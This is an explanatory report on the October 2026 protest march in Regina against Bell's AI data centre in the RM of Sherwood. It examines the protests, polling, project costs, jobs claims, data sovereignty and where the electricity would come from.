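# The Regina march against Bell's AI data centre, October 2026

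## The march of 3 October and the protests before it

On Saturday 3 October 2026, opponents of an AI data centre rallied in front of city hall in Regina, Saskatchewan, and then marched around the downtown. The telecommunications company Bell Canada is building the data centre just outside the city. Bell began construction in April on a first phase of 300 megawatts, and on 14 September it announced an expansion that could bring the site to 1,200 megawatts.

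The march was part of a National Day of Protest against AI data centres, with demonstrations in several Canadian and American cities. Chiong (2026), in *Community rallies against the AI data centre*, reported in the University of Regina's student newspaper that the local marchers opposed the construction already under way and were still demanding transparency. A rally in Edmonton that weekend drew more than 100 people outside the Alberta legislature, according to Appel (2026) in *Anti-datacentre rally in Edmonton emphasizes Indigenous rights*.

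The size of the Regina crowd, the organisers, the speakers, any slogans and the exact route are all unconfirmed. The crowd size matters most, because a march of a thousand people would be much stronger evidence of opposition in the city than a march of fifty.

### Data centres, megawatts and three governments

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Cloud storage, social media and the financial system all depend on such buildings, and Canada has 194 of them in operation, according to The Breach's *Inside the rising country-wide movement against AI data centres*. An AI data centre trains AI models, which means adjusting them repeatedly on large amounts of data, and runs the finished models when people ask them questions. Both jobs take an enormous amount of computation. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into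 heat, so a large site needs a large power supply and a way to remove the heat. Most of the worry in Regina about power bills, water and noise comes from those two needs.

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which something uses or produces electricity. It equals a million watts, or roughly what 650 electric kettles draw when boiling at once. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The industry calls the largest data centres "hyperscale". The term has no fixed legal definition, but 50 MW is a common threshold. A toolkit from the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, equates 50 MW with the electricity used by about 37,500 homes, according to Vancity Lookout's *In cities across Canada, hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre* (2026).

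At that rate, Bell's first phase would use as much power as 225,000 homes, and the full campus as much as 900,000. Regina has roughly 250,000 people, and therefore many fewer than 225,000 homes. Mairin Loewen, a policy researcher with Urban Climate Leadership, told The Breach that the Sherwood project, even before its expansion, would use more power than all the homes in Regina, and these figures support her claim.

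The site lies outside Regina's city limits, in the Rural Municipality (RM) of Sherwood, which surrounds the city. The RM's council decides land use at the site. The province owns SaskPower, the electricity company, and sets the rules for large data centres. It had also appointed four new members to the RM's council by the time the project came up for a decision. The city has a smaller role, with some say over planning near its edge. According to 620 CKRM, a Regina radio station, a document that came out in February showed that the city knew of the project and had waived its requirement for a concept plan and secondary planning.

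Regina residents who dislike the project cannot vote for the RM council, which has the most direct say over the land. Protesters still went to all three governments over the year, starting with the provincial legislature in April. They went to the RM's offices in September and to city hall, which has the least power over the site, in October.

### From petition to protest, February to September

News of the project broke in mid-February, a month before Bell formally announced it on 16 March. Two petitions went up on Change.org within days. *Stop the construction of an AI data center near Regina*, dated 13 February, warns of higher power bills, noise, air pollution and strain on the city's water. *Stop the Bell Fabric AI data centre from being built*, dated 16 February, drew far more signatures. It is apparently the petition by a 14-year-old Regina resident that had close to 11,000 signatures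 when Global News reported on it on 23 March (Kitchen, 2026, *Opposition to proposed AI data centre growing in Regina*).

By mid-September the larger petition had 14,339 signatures. It averaged about 300 a day over the first five weeks and about 20 a day over the following six months. In one week in mid-September, 60 people signed. Most of the signatures therefore came before the rallies began, and the total mainly reflects the first reaction to the news.

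The petition's total also doesn't show how many signers live in Regina or Sherwood, or even in Saskatchewan, though Change.org takes steps to verify that they are real people. The petition's arguments are about data centres in general, and some are questionable. Its author says a large data centre uses five million gallons of water a day, whereas Bell says its closed-loop cooling system will need no municipal water for operations. The author also cites rising power bills in Abilene, Texas, and describes it as a town about 60% larger than Regina, but Abilene is smaller.

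The press also confused the two petitions. An early article in the student paper The Carillon, *$1.7B AI centre planned for Regina area attracts cheers, jeers*, credited the 13 February petition with 10,000 signatures. That petition had only 2,408 in mid-June, so the 10,000 almost certainly belong to the other one.

Between Bell's announcement and the middle of April, residents also held several in-person events, including a letter-writing campaign. CTV News, which belongs to Bell's parent company BCE, covered the campaign and reported complaints about Bell's lack of transparency and worries about water, power and data safety. The organiser, Jay-Jay Bigsky, said that he and other residents had been phoning and emailing people to spread the word. "We're speaking, we're gathering. But it feels like we're not being heard," he told CTV. His group's petition had just under 1,900 signatures at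 the time, which suggests it was the smaller of the two on Change.org.

Bigsky thought a data centre would do harm anywhere in the province, not only at the chosen site. He saw AI as another money-making fad, like bitcoin and NFTs, the digital collectibles that boomed and crashed a few years earlier. Many who later protested alongside him wanted something narrower, such as a slower decision or more information, and this difference within the opposition recurred at nearly every event.

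The next event was a rally outside the Saskatchewan legislature on Saturday 18 April. CBC News' *Regina residents rally against proposed AI data centre* (2026) reported nearly 200 people. The news aggregator Ground News' *Protest against AI Data Centre takes place at Sask. legislative building* lists the same CBC text with "over 100" in the headline, and 620 CKRM reported "hundreds". The best estimate is a little under 200, since "over 100" is compatible with CBC's figure and "hundreds" is loose.

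The march was timed to fall two days before the RM's council was due to consider its development agreement with Bell, a contract that sets the conditions for the project. Protesters complained that nobody had consulted them, and Bigsky asked why there was "such a rush being put on such a huge project". He also called it an injustice that members appointed by the province, rather than elected by local voters, would help to decide.

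Shanon Zachidniak, who represents Ward 8 on Regina's city council, made the same argument in more procedural terms. She wanted the decision to wait until after the RM's election later that year, so that elected councillors could make it. She said the city's administration had told her in brief emails that it had no concerns about the project. She was not satisfied, and thought the city should have the information and procedures to assess something this large itself. The RM's council still approved the agreement that month, and Bell started to build.

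By then people in other cities were organising against local data centres. Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old university student in Vancouver who had never been to a protest, put up posters with a friend for a demonstration in May against two data centres linked to the telecommunications company Telus. More than 500 people came. His group, NO AI Vancouver, took part in the first national day of protest on 27 June. Guerric Haché, one of its organisers, told Vancity Lookout that it extended to 13 other cities in five provinces.

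Two of the events were in Saskatchewan. In *National day of protest for AI data centres on Saturday*, Miller (2026) reported plans for a panel discussion, a protest and a potluck in Regina's Victoria Park, and for a gathering at city hall in the smaller city of Moose Jaw. A group called Say No to Regina AI Data Centre told Miller that residents would speak out against the rapid spread of hyperscale sites and the lack of transparency around them.

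Vancity Lookout's account of the day gives a second group name, No Data Centres on Treaty Land, which refers to the treaties between the Crown and First Nations that cover the region. Taya Triffo, one of the organisers, said residents had formed the group after learning of Bell's plans, and that the June event was its fourth protest in Regina. Another opponent, identified only as Lynn, listed the residents' concerns as government accountability, treaty obligations, water, power costs, noise and the kind of energy future that a 300 MW project would help lock in. Lynn said the issue had brought together urban and rural people, Indigenous and non-Indigenous, and that they deserved "basic answers" about something "only steps away from residential neighbourhoods".

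Anne Pasek, who studies data centres and climate politics at Trent University, saw a "country-wide democratic gap" in the national day. She says developers move fast while communities lack the information and time to weigh a proposal. Regina's experience fits that description fairly well. The pace of development is quick. Canada has five hyperscale data centres in operation, and estimates of the number in development range from at least 96, in Vancity Lookout's report, to 159, in a York University study that The Breach describes. Alberta, which borders Saskatchewan, accounts for 93 per cent of the planned capacity.

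Opponents elsewhere had achieved more by that summer. In Winnipeg, an online petition drew over 13,500 signatures, slightly fewer than the Regina one had by September, and Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, rejected a proposed 500 MW centre. The Breach credits the petition for his decision. In Hamilton, Ontario, residents packed the council chamber in early June, and on 24 June the city council advanced a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

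Why did similar pressure get nowhere in Regina? Part of the answer is probably who held the power. Hamilton's councillors could act because the proposed sites were in their own city, and Manitoba's premier was willing to say no, while in Saskatchewan the provincial government was promoting the project alongside Bell. Timing must have counted too. Hamilton's residents were fighting proposals, and Bell had been building since April. (The Breach is openly sympathetic to the movement, so its account of what caused what deserves some caution.)

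Bell announced the expansion on 14 September, giving the Regina campaign a new and bigger target. The next day the New Democrats, the official opposition in the legislature, launched a petition for a pause in construction (Chiong, 2026, *AI data centre expansion faces growing opposition*). On the afternoon of 23 September, protesters marched around the RM of Sherwood's council building with noisemakers, trying to disrupt the meeting inside. The council later let them in to state their concerns, and its members eventually left while the protesters chanted "people over profit".

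Olecko (2026), in *Protesters disrupt RM of Sherwood meeting over Bell AI data centre expansion*, spoke to three protesters, who had different complaints. Sally Mahood, a retired family physician, does not oppose AI in medicine but objects to data centres on this scale, which she sees as a pursuit of profit with no humanitarian use. Taran Ulrich was frustrated that "this was not a democratic process" and thought this resonated most with people. Wendy Wiest was annoyed with the New Democrats for staying away after holding their own press conference on data centres earlier that day. She wanted the party's politicians to stand with the protesters and act like leaders.

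The march from city hall followed ten days later. In under eight months, the opposition had gone from online petitions to a disrupted council meeting and part in a protest day held in two countries. It is unclear whether the crowds grew over that time, because there are no comparable head counts after April.

### What people in Saskatchewan think

A rally of 200 people cannot show what the rest of a city thinks. On 5 November Mirko Bibic, the chief executive of BCE, Bell's parent company, told financial analysts that the community in and around Regina and Sherwood was "very supportive actually". He acknowledged concerns "in some segments" and said the company was trying to address them, as Hudes (2026) reported for The Canadian Press in *Bell's data centre in Saskatchewan faces opposition*. Bibic also pointed to the more than 1,100 workers on the site and to the backing of the George Gordon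 First Nation, a community north of Regina. Both are relevant to who benefits from the project, but they do not measure opinion among the people who live nearby.

Polls from earlier in the year suggest otherwise, although they were about AI data centres in general, not Bell's. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) is the least favourable to Bibic's claim. It reports an online survey of 7 to 11 May, which included a question about a large AI data centre within a few blocks of the respondent's home. In Saskatchewan, 67 per cent would oppose one, 11 per cent would support it and 22 per cent were unsure. Nationally, 68 per cent were opposed and 15 per cent in favour. Opposition was slightly higher among rural Canadians, at 73 per cent, than among urban ones, at 67 per cent, and Bell's site is in a rural municipality.

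Few people want any large industrial building "within a few blocks", though, and most of Regina's residents live much further than that from Bell's site. Leger's *AI Data Centres* (2026), a survey of 10 to 13 July, asked a milder question, about data centres in the respondent's own province. Nationally, opinion was almost evenly split, with 44 per cent in favour and 42 per cent against. Different firms ran the two polls two months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole gap between the results, but it very likely explains most of it.

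Even on the milder question, 53 per cent of respondents in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which Leger combined, were opposed and 32 per cent were in favour. Twenty-eight per cent were strongly opposed and 5 per cent strongly in favour. Four in five were concerned about household electricity bills, and the same share about the environment.

These regional samples are small, with 119 people for Angus Reid and 125 for Leger. If they were random samples, each percentage would have a margin of error of about nine points. Leger's 21-point lead for the opponents would still exceed the margin of error for a lead in a sample of that size, which is about 16 points. Leger's figures do not separate Saskatchewan from Manitoba, where Winnipeg had just been through its own fight over a data centre.

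The poll question closest to Regina's situation is probably the one Abacus Data asked Canadians in March, about an AI data centre in their own community. Reevely and Hemmadi (2026), writing in the business publication The Logic, reported that 16 per cent would support one, 34 per cent would oppose it, and 39 per cent, the largest group, gave a conditional answer. Of the three polls on a site close to home, this one has the most favourable result for Bell, because it suggests that many people were undecided and might be won over by the right terms. But the figures are national, and opponents still outnumbered supporters by about two to one.

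So "very supportive" is hard to reconcile with the polling. It seems more likely than not that the project's opponents outnumber its supporters in Regina, but no survey of the city or of Sherwood has shown this. Opinion may also have shifted in either direction since the summer, as workers arrived on the site and the protests spread. All three pollsters finished their interviews before 14 September, when the project was still a quarter of the size Bell now has in mind.

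## What Bell is building, who pays and who will use it

The first phase of Bell's project has tenants, a power supply and buildings under construction. The 900 MW expansion has none of these yet, but many of the largest figures in the dispute, such as $50 billion in investment and 600 permanent jobs, depend on it.

Bell AI Fabric, the AI computing business that Bell founded in May 2025, will own and run the data centre. Bell sold 25 of its ordinary data centres in 2020 for 1.04 billion Canadian dollars, when most North American telephone companies were leaving the business to spend on fibre, according to *Inside Bell's all-Canadian plan to power the country's AI future* (Hemmadi, 2026). AI Fabric began with plans for six sites in British Columbia and has since added one in Manitoba and the Sherwood site near Regina. Bell's *Building Canada's AI economy* gives nearly 400 MW of committed capacity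 across the three provinces, so Sherwood makes up about three quarters of it. A 1,200 MW campus at Regina would by itself exceed the national goal of at least 800 MW by half.

### The first phase

When Bell (2026) announced the project on 16 March, it expected its own capital spending to be about $1.7 billion, including $1.3 billion in 2026. It plans to fund this with debt and cash on hand. The amount is large even for BCE, whose capital spending on all its businesses was $3.7 billion in 2025. BCE cut its forecast of 2026 free cash flow (roughly the cash left after running costs and capital spending) from $3.3–3.5 billion to $2.1–2.3 billion. It also raised its target for 2028 AI services revenue from about $1.5 billion to about $2 billion.

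The site covers 65 hectares of farmland, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Vice-President's response*. The data centre's four halls will open one at a time. The first is due in the first half of 2027, and in July Bell still planned to open all four that year.

Three provincially owned companies are involved in the project. SaskPower will supply the electricity and planned to finish the first stage of the transmission link by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026). SaskEnergy would provide natural gas for generators on the site. SaskTel, the provincial telephone company, will connect the data centre to Bell's national fibre network and work with Bell to sell AI services to SaskTel's customers.

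Work on the site began on 21 April, the day after the RM's council approved the development agreement. Bell (2026) named the early contractors on 4 May. Hipperson Construction of Regina managed the early works, Maxie's Excavating of Saskatoon did the earthmoving, and several other firms with Regina offices did the piling and supplied steel and concrete. On 14 May, Bell (2026) chose Bird Construction as lead builder. Bird has its headquarters in Ontario but started in Moose Jaw in 1920. Regina's Alton Tangedal Architect is the architect of record, and George Gordon Developments, the business arm of the George Gordon First Nation, began by providing site services.

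Bell also has a financial interest in Bird's success. Bird agreed to give Bell warrants, which are rights to buy up to 2.6 million Bird shares later at a fixed price of $52 each. Bell earns 750,000 of the warrants when Bird delivers the Sherwood data centre, and the rest only if Bird delivers other data centres for Bell within five years.

Construction has moved quickly. Cairns (2026) reported in *Bell touts Saskatchewan AI expansion as jobs, investment grow* that John Watson, who heads Bell's business and AI division, counted around 450 people on the site in mid-September and expected the number to reach nearly 1,000. Two days before the march, Quintet (2026) reported in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI Data Centre Takes Shape Ahead of 2027 Opening* that the figure was more than 500 and all four buildings were taking shape. Bibic's figure of 1,100 in early November would mean that the crew had doubled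 in five weeks. That can happen when electricians and pipefitters arrive, but the wording in Hudes's report could also describe a count of everyone who has worked there since April. If 1,100 people are on the site at one time, Bell has already passed the 800 construction jobs it promised in March.

The size of the first phase is unclear. Hemmadi and Quintet both report four buildings, while another count is six, perhaps because it includes buildings without computers. The province described a "90,000 square foot data centre development", which is about the area of one Canadian football field with its end zones. That is very small for 300 MW of computers, so the figure may describe a single building.

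Bell's account of where the parts come from has also changed. In May it said that a plant in Brandon, Manitoba, would make the building components. The November version of its project page for Regina residents says they come from a plant at Clavet, Saskatchewan, that belongs to the same group of companies, and that 65 to 70 per cent of each building is produced in the province. Bell may simply have moved the work. The page also says that about 98 per cent of construction spending involved no US-made goods. That figure leaves out the computers, which will cost far more than the buildings.

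### Landlord and tenants

Bell is much like a landlord at Sherwood. It puts up the buildings, brings in power and fibre, and installs the cooling, while tenants bring their own servers and chips. Curtis Millen, BCE's chief financial officer, told Hemmadi that not buying the chips improves Bell's returns because the company has to invest less.

Both tenants are American. Cerebras, a California company, has taken up to 160 MW. It makes AI chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut a wafer into many small chips. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, has taken the rest. Both companies sell computing to others, so most of the people using the Sherwood machines will be customers of Cerebras or CoreWeave rather than Bell.

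Because of this division of labour, the $1.7 billion covers only part of the data centre's cost. A federal Innovation Department analysis cited by Hemmadi puts the cost of an AI data centre at up to $33.5 million per megawatt, nearly two thirds of it for computing equipment. Bell is spending about $5.6 million per megawatt. Without the equipment, the federal figure is still more than $11 million, about twice as much. That is a large gap, even though the federal figure is the top of a range and Bell says standard designs and prefabricated parts have kept its costs down.

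Bibic has valued the tenants' hardware at roughly $10 billion. Adding Bell's own spending brings the cost of the first phase to about $11.7 billion, or $39 million per megawatt. Bell pays about one-seventh of the total.

According to an early Global News report, *Bell Canada to build large data centre outside Regina*, Bibic said that BCE itself would spend $10 billion on hardware from the two American companies. This is almost certainly a misunderstanding. *Bell AI Fabric to build new 300 MW data centre in Saskatchewan*, from the telecom trade publication Cartt.ca, says the tenants will supply the hardware. Millen confirmed the arrangement in July, and BCE's forecasts for investors leave no room for another $10 billion.

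Bell does not discuss its contracts, but Cerebras disclosed what is probably the Sherwood lease in a filing for its stock market listing. The ten-year lease for a data centre in Canada, signed in March 2026, is worth US$2.2 billion. That is US$220 million a year, or about US$1.4 million per megawatt for 160 megawatts. If CoreWeave pays a similar rate, the first phase would bring in a little over half a billion Canadian dollars a year, in line with the $500 million BCE added to its 2028 revenue target. Vince Valentini, an analyst at TD Cowen, thinks Bell's spending on AI infrastructure could pay for itself in as little as five years, compared with up to 20 for fibre.

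The arrangement leaves Bell with less to lose if AI chips fall in value, but the tenants own the most expensive part of the data centre and could take it elsewhere. Ben Beveridge, a Saskatchewan consultant, raised this objection in the magazine Policy Options, noting that no published term requires the tenants to stay. Cerebras's ten-year lease partly answers the objection if it is the one for Sherwood. No lease length is public for CoreWeave.

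Bell says it has not asked for or received a subsidy from the province or any municipality, and that it will pay for its own utility connections. Beveridge replies that the province is still making a large contribution, because its companies are building transmission lines, fibre links and a gas pipeline for the project. Both could be right if Bell ends up covering the cost of that work, but the contracts that would show whether it will are not public.

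### The expansion

Bibic announced the expansion at an investment summit in Toronto, where Premier Scott Moe and Prime Minister Mark Carney also spoke. Bell and the province had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. It covers up to 900 MW of additional capacity, built in phases, which could mean up to nine more buildings constructed from 2027 to 2030 or later. A new gas-fired power plant on a separate site would supply the electricity. Bell also plans to put the head office of AI Fabric in the Regina area.

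Bell (2026) estimated that total investment "could exceed $50 billion" and called it the largest capital investment in Saskatchewan's history. The province called it the largest by a private company in Canada's history, according to CJME's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026). Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for the province's Crown corporations, spoke of a "$52-billion expansion".

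Harrison's phrase probably overstates how much of the money is new. Bell's $50 billion figure covers the full 1.2 GW campus, including the first phase, and counts the tenants' computers and the power plant as well as the buildings. Four times the $11.7 billion cost of the first phase is about $47 billion, and a large gas plant could easily account for the rest. The expansion alone would then cost about $38–40 billion.

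Bell would pay only a small part of the $50 billion. Most of it would have to come from tenants and from a partner that builds the power plant, and Bell has not named any of them. At the first phase's rate of $5.6 million per megawatt, 900 MW of buildings would cost Bell about $5 billion, plus whatever share of the power plant it takes on. That $5 billion is more than BCE's capital spending in 2025, and BCE had net debt of about $40 billion at the end of that year. In October BCE agreed to a $2.45 billion sale of 49.9 per cent of a new company that will own its wireless towers. Scotiabank analyst Maher Yaghi expects money from the sale to support more capacity in Saskatchewan.

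Bell warned investors in its announcement that there is "no assurance that the expansion will occur", and on its project page it answers "No" to the question of whether the expansion is a done deal. Bell says it will not start building until it has every approval and a commercial agreement with a tenant. The province has approved the expansion under its Data Centre Framework, but permits and environmental assessments are still to come.

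Power may be harder for Bell to secure than tenants. Valentini told Hemmadi in July that a company with faster access to land and power than its rivals "can easily sell out that capacity". Bell could draw on SaskPower's existing plants for the first phase, but somebody has to build a new plant to supply the other 900 MW, and a tenant may not want to commit to a start date before that plant has its permits.

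The headquarters is a smaller promise, and easier to keep because it needs no gas plant. In September Bell wrote that it "will establish" the head office, but on its project page it writes that it "intends to" do so.

### Jobs and "economic value"

Bell and the province have published several sets of figures for the benefits. The table lists them, with any basis that Bell or the province has given.

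| Promise | First phase: Bell, March | Full campus: Bell, September | Full campus: province, September | Full campus: Bell's project page | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction jobs | at least 800 | 800 to 1,200 | – | up to 1,200 | none |
| Permanent jobs | at least 80 | up to 600 | up to 500, plus about 100 in management | 280 to 500, plus 100 at head office | none |
| Off-site jobs | up to 750 | up to 3,000 | about 3,000 | up to 3,000 | "industry research"; "precedents in other markets" |
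| Headline sum | up to $12 billion in "economic value" | more than $50 billion invested | $52 billion invested | more than $50 billion invested | Bibic: Bell's spending plus tenants' hardware, for the $12 billion |

The expansion would quadruple the project but barely enlarge the construction crew. It would mainly keep a crew that size employed for longer, "through 2030 and beyond" in Bell's words. For a building worker in Regina, that may be worth more than a bigger crew for one year.

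The figures for permanent jobs differ but can be reconciled. Bell's figure of up to 600 combines 500 operations jobs with 100 head office jobs. Its project page gives a range for operations that starts at 280, so the total could be as low as 380. The province's figure of 500 also includes people who would run the power plant.

I would put much less weight on the off-site jobs. 

The estimate rose from 750 jobs in March to 3,000 in September, exactly four times as many for exactly four times the power, which suggests simple multiplication. Neither Bell nor the province has named the research or the other markets behind the estimates. The province also turned the March figure from an upper limit into part of a minimum. Bell had written that "as many as 750" such jobs could result, but the province added all 750 to the 800 temporary construction jobs and the 80 permanent ones and announced "a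 minimum of 1630 jobs overall".

In March, Bell described the $12 billion as economic value for the province, including jobs, tax revenue and "broader economic benefits". But according to Beveridge, Bibic told BNN Bloomberg, a business channel that BCE owns, that the figure combines Bell's $1.7 billion with the tenants' $10 billion of hardware. Wealth Professional's *Bell to invest $1.7 billion in Saskatchewan AI data centre build* likewise describes nearly $12 billion of "private AI infrastructure". If so, the $12 billion is the cost of the data centre, and most of it goes to chip and server makers outside Saskatchewan. The province would collect sales tax on the hardware, but would gain far less than the purchase price.

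Bell explains how it calculated its national totals, which assume 800 MW. It uses Statistics Canada's input-output multipliers, which estimate how much activity a dollar spent in one industry generates in others. It estimates the tenants' spending using a Goldman Sachs benchmark and includes the replacement of hardware over the life of the contracts. It is unclear whether Bell used any of these methods for the Saskatchewan figure.

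The first phase would create 80 permanent jobs on an investment of $1.7 billion, or about 47 jobs per billion dollars. The full campus would create 600 on $50 billion, or 12 per billion. These ratios aren't directly comparable because the $1.7 billion covers only Bell's spending, while the $50 billion includes the tenants' computers and a power plant.

Including the tenants' hardware in the first phase's cost lowers its figure to about 7 permanent jobs per billion dollars. Excluding the head office, the full campus would have 6 to 10, with the power plant's staff counted in the upper figure. So the expansion would probably create about as many permanent jobs per dollar as the first phase. Both figures are very low because data centres are filled with expensive machines that need few people to look after them.

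Tax may matter more to the province than jobs do. Bell estimates that it and its partners will pay $3 billion in provincial sales tax "on the initial build". Saskatchewan's rate is 6 per cent, so that estimate implies $50 billion in taxable purchases, the cost of the entire 1.2 GW campus. The first phase would yield about $700 million at most. Bell also expects to add $8 million to the RM's property-tax base, though it does not make clear whether this is a yearly payment.

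None of the job figures is a public commitment. Beveridge contrasts them with the terms for the Jansen potash mine, which the Australian company BHP is building in Saskatchewan. The mine will draw about as much power as Bell's first phase. He says BHP's agreements include a defined royalty and binding rules on employment and procurement. He thinks the province could have asked Bell for the same terms because Bell needed the province's electricity.

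### Whose law would cover the data

Moe and Carney both defend the project on sovereignty grounds. Moe argued in Toronto that data centres increasingly hold Canadians' personal, financial and commercial information, and that Canada must either build them or leave control of its data to other countries. Carney said the project would "keep control of the most important things in our lives" and called it the largest sovereign AI infrastructure in Canada. In March, Bibic promised that governments, researchers and companies could use leading AI technology while keeping their data "in Canada managed by Canadians under Canadian laws".

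This argument has some merit. If a Canadian hospital runs an AI model on servers in Virginia, its data is in another country, where local authorities can seize the machines. If the servers are in Sherwood, a Canadian company controls the building, the power and the network connection, and Canadian courts can enforce orders there.

But the companies that own the servers, CoreWeave and Cerebras, are American. The US CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, lets American authorities use a warrant or other legal order to obtain data controlled by a technology company under US jurisdiction, wherever the data is stored. An American court could therefore order either company to hand over customer data that it controls at Sherwood. For this reason, Beveridge distinguishes residency, which means that data stays on Canadian soil, from sovereignty, which means that the operator answers only to Canadian law. Bell's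 March announcement mostly promised residency. It said that data would remain in Canada and meet "strict chain-of-custody and residency requirements".

A member of the George Gordon First Nation took the objection further in May, in a request for a federal assessment (Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, 2026). The request quotes a Canadian government white paper that concluded Canada will not have full sovereignty over its data while a service provider operating in the country is subject to foreign law. It also notes that CoreWeave launched a division in October 2025 to serve US government agencies and defence contractors.

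Some of the request's claims are overstated. It calls the data centre "a U.S. defence infrastructure asset", but having a tenant with military customers elsewhere does not show that military work will run at Sherwood. It also says that Canadian courts will have no jurisdiction over the most sensitive data there, but the CLOUD Act leaves Canadian jurisdiction in place and adds an American claim to the same data. A company subject to both may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

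How much this matters depends on who holds the data and the encryption keys. The province wrote in March that AI workloads would run on the computing platforms of Bell and its tenants, with storage in "Bell's sovereign AI cloud". If Bell stores the data and the tenants only process it, an order to CoreWeave would reach much less data. Encryption could also help if the customer keeps the keys, but computers normally have to decrypt data to work on it, so the tenant's machines would still handle it in readable form for a time. US courts have some reach over Bell too, because BCE owns an American internet company, Ziply Fiber, but a claim on data in Bell's Canadian cloud would be harder to make.

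Bell has promised to dedicate "a significant portion" of the data centre's power to sovereign computing, but neither Bell nor the province has said how much. Beveridge found no public document that defines the share, explains how anyone would track the data, or states what "sovereign" legally requires of Bell and its tenants. Cerebras and CoreWeave have taken all 300 MW. Unless one of them gives up some of that capacity, Canadian users will have to use machines owned by an American company for their portion, perhaps buying access through Bell.

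Bell advertises a "fully sovereign stack" for one phase of its site at Merritt, British Columbia, where its partners are the Canadian companies Cohere, Hypertec and Buzz HPC. That phase has a capacity of 6.5 MW, about a fiftieth of the capacity Bell is building at Sherwood.

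## Where the electricity would come from

SaskPower will provide 300 MW from the provincial grid for the first phase of Bell's campus. If Bell builds the expansion, the campus would keep that supply and need another 900 MW, which Bell must find itself and plans to generate by burning natural gas.

### How much electricity this is

Running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, a 300 MW data centre would use about 2.6 million megawatt-hours (MWh), or 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), of electricity. A 1,200 MW campus running the same way would use 10.5 TWh.

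SaskPower's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports sales of 24.3 TWh for the year to 31 March 2026 and a peak demand of 3,825 MW. The first phase would equal about 11 per cent of those sales and 8 per cent of the peak. The full campus would equal 43 per cent of sales and 31 per cent of the peak. It would use slightly more electricity than all of SaskPower's large industrial customers, including potash mines, pipelines and pulp mills, bought that year.

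SaskPower's sales grew by 0.3 TWh over the year. The first phase would add nearly eight times as much, and Bell hopes to open all of it in 2027.

According to SaskPower's *2026-27 First Quarter Financial Report* (2026), one gigawatt-hour (a thousandth of a TWh) supplies 125 typical households for a year. At that rate, the first phase would use as much electricity as about 330,000 households, well above the 225,000 that the Council of Canadians' ratio implies. The local figure is probably higher because most Saskatchewan homes heat with gas and so use less electricity than the Canadian average.

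These energy figures are upper limits, because a data centre rarely draws its full capacity all year. At 80 per cent of capacity, the first phase would use 2.1 TWh a year and the full campus 8.4 TWh.

### SaskPower's 300 MW

Premier Moe said in March that he had no concerns about supplying the first phase. SaskPower's generating capacity of 6,191 MW is well above its peak demand of 3,825 MW, but not all of that capacity can be counted on at once. Wind and solar make up 15 per cent of it and may produce almost nothing on a still winter night. Because of breakdowns and maintenance, SaskPower's generating units were available only 82.4 per cent of the time last year, against a target of 85 per cent, and coal plants had the worst record.

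Leaving out wind and solar and applying that availability rate to the rest gives a rough estimate of 4,340 MW. Subtracting peak demand and the 332 MW that SaskPower keeps in reserve leaves about 180 MW, less than Bell needs. This estimate is too low, because utilities schedule much of their maintenance for mild months and can import power in an emergency. Still, SaskPower has much less to spare than its headline capacity suggests.

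More supply is planned. SaskPower expects its 370 MW Aspen gas plant to open in December 2027, and it will buy up to 62 MW from a potash mine at Bethune from late 2026. New lines to the United States, due by 2027, will be able to carry up to 650 MW. Bell's first hall should open before Aspen, but demand will rise to 300 MW in stages as each hall opens.

Harrison, the Crown corporations minister, said the project depended on refurbishing units 4 and 5 of the Boundary Dam coal plant, according to *Opportunity Knocks*, a June policy paper from the University of Regina by Longo and Hurlbert. The two units would return about 278 MW to the grid. Harrison said the project would not have been announced without available coal power.

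SaskPower intends to extend the lives of all seven of its coal units, which it estimates will cost $2.6 billion. This is a very early estimate, with a stated range of 50 per cent below to 100 per cent above, or $1.3 billion to $5.2 billion. The estimate was $900 million in late 2025, according to Beveridge in Policy Options.

Bell is probably one of several customers that made the coal programme attractive. Longo and Hurlbert come close to saying that the province went back to coal for Bell, describing a recommitment to coal "to enable a single commercial project". That seems too strong, because the seven units have about five times the capacity Bell needs, and the province published its coal plan, as a bridge to nuclear power, in October 2025, five months before it announced the data centre. The two decisions may still have overlapped, since Bibic said in March that Bell had first taken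 its idea to the premier "several months ago". Harrison's remarks make it hard to describe the first phase as independent of coal.

The refurbishment may also put unit 5, one of the two units that Harrison named, out of service for part of the period when Bell's halls are opening. SaskPower plans to begin construction on the unit in 2027. It expects such work to take 12 to 15 months per unit, though it will do unit 5 in stages.

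Grid supply is scarce. CJME reported in August that a data centre proposed for Moose Jaw is not going ahead because it could not get the electrical capacity it needed.

The Government of Saskatchewan says the gas generators planned for the first phase would provide backup and help meet the data centre's peak demand. Longo and Hurlbert put the generators' capacity at 300 MW, enough to power the whole first phase. Running them on the coldest evenings would ease the strain on SaskPower when it has the least spare capacity, but no published document commits Bell to doing so.

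### Bring Your Own Power

Saskatchewan's Data Centre Framework, published in August, includes a rule called Bring Your Own Power, which requires new data centres to supply their own electricity. Its stated aim is to avoid burdening the grid or using up power that the province could export. Harrison announced it at Bell's construction site, where the first phase will run on SaskPower's electricity. He said the Bell project was unique because the province had the power available and wanted to get the project going quickly.

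The rule applies to the expansion, and Bell has chosen gas. Bell's application to the RM of Sherwood places the plant "at a location further from Regina", which is the most specific public statement about where it will go. Smith (2026), in *Site plan for Bell AI data centre expansion near Regina revealed*, reported the phrase on 7 October, four days after the march. Bell has not announced who will own the plant, who will supply its gas, how its electricity will reach the campus or what will happen when it breaks down.

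It is unclear who would own the power plant, partly because the rule gives developers a choice. A developer may "develop or arrange for" its own generation, according to *Shaping Data Centre Development*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Blakes. Bell could therefore contract with a power company instead of owning a plant.

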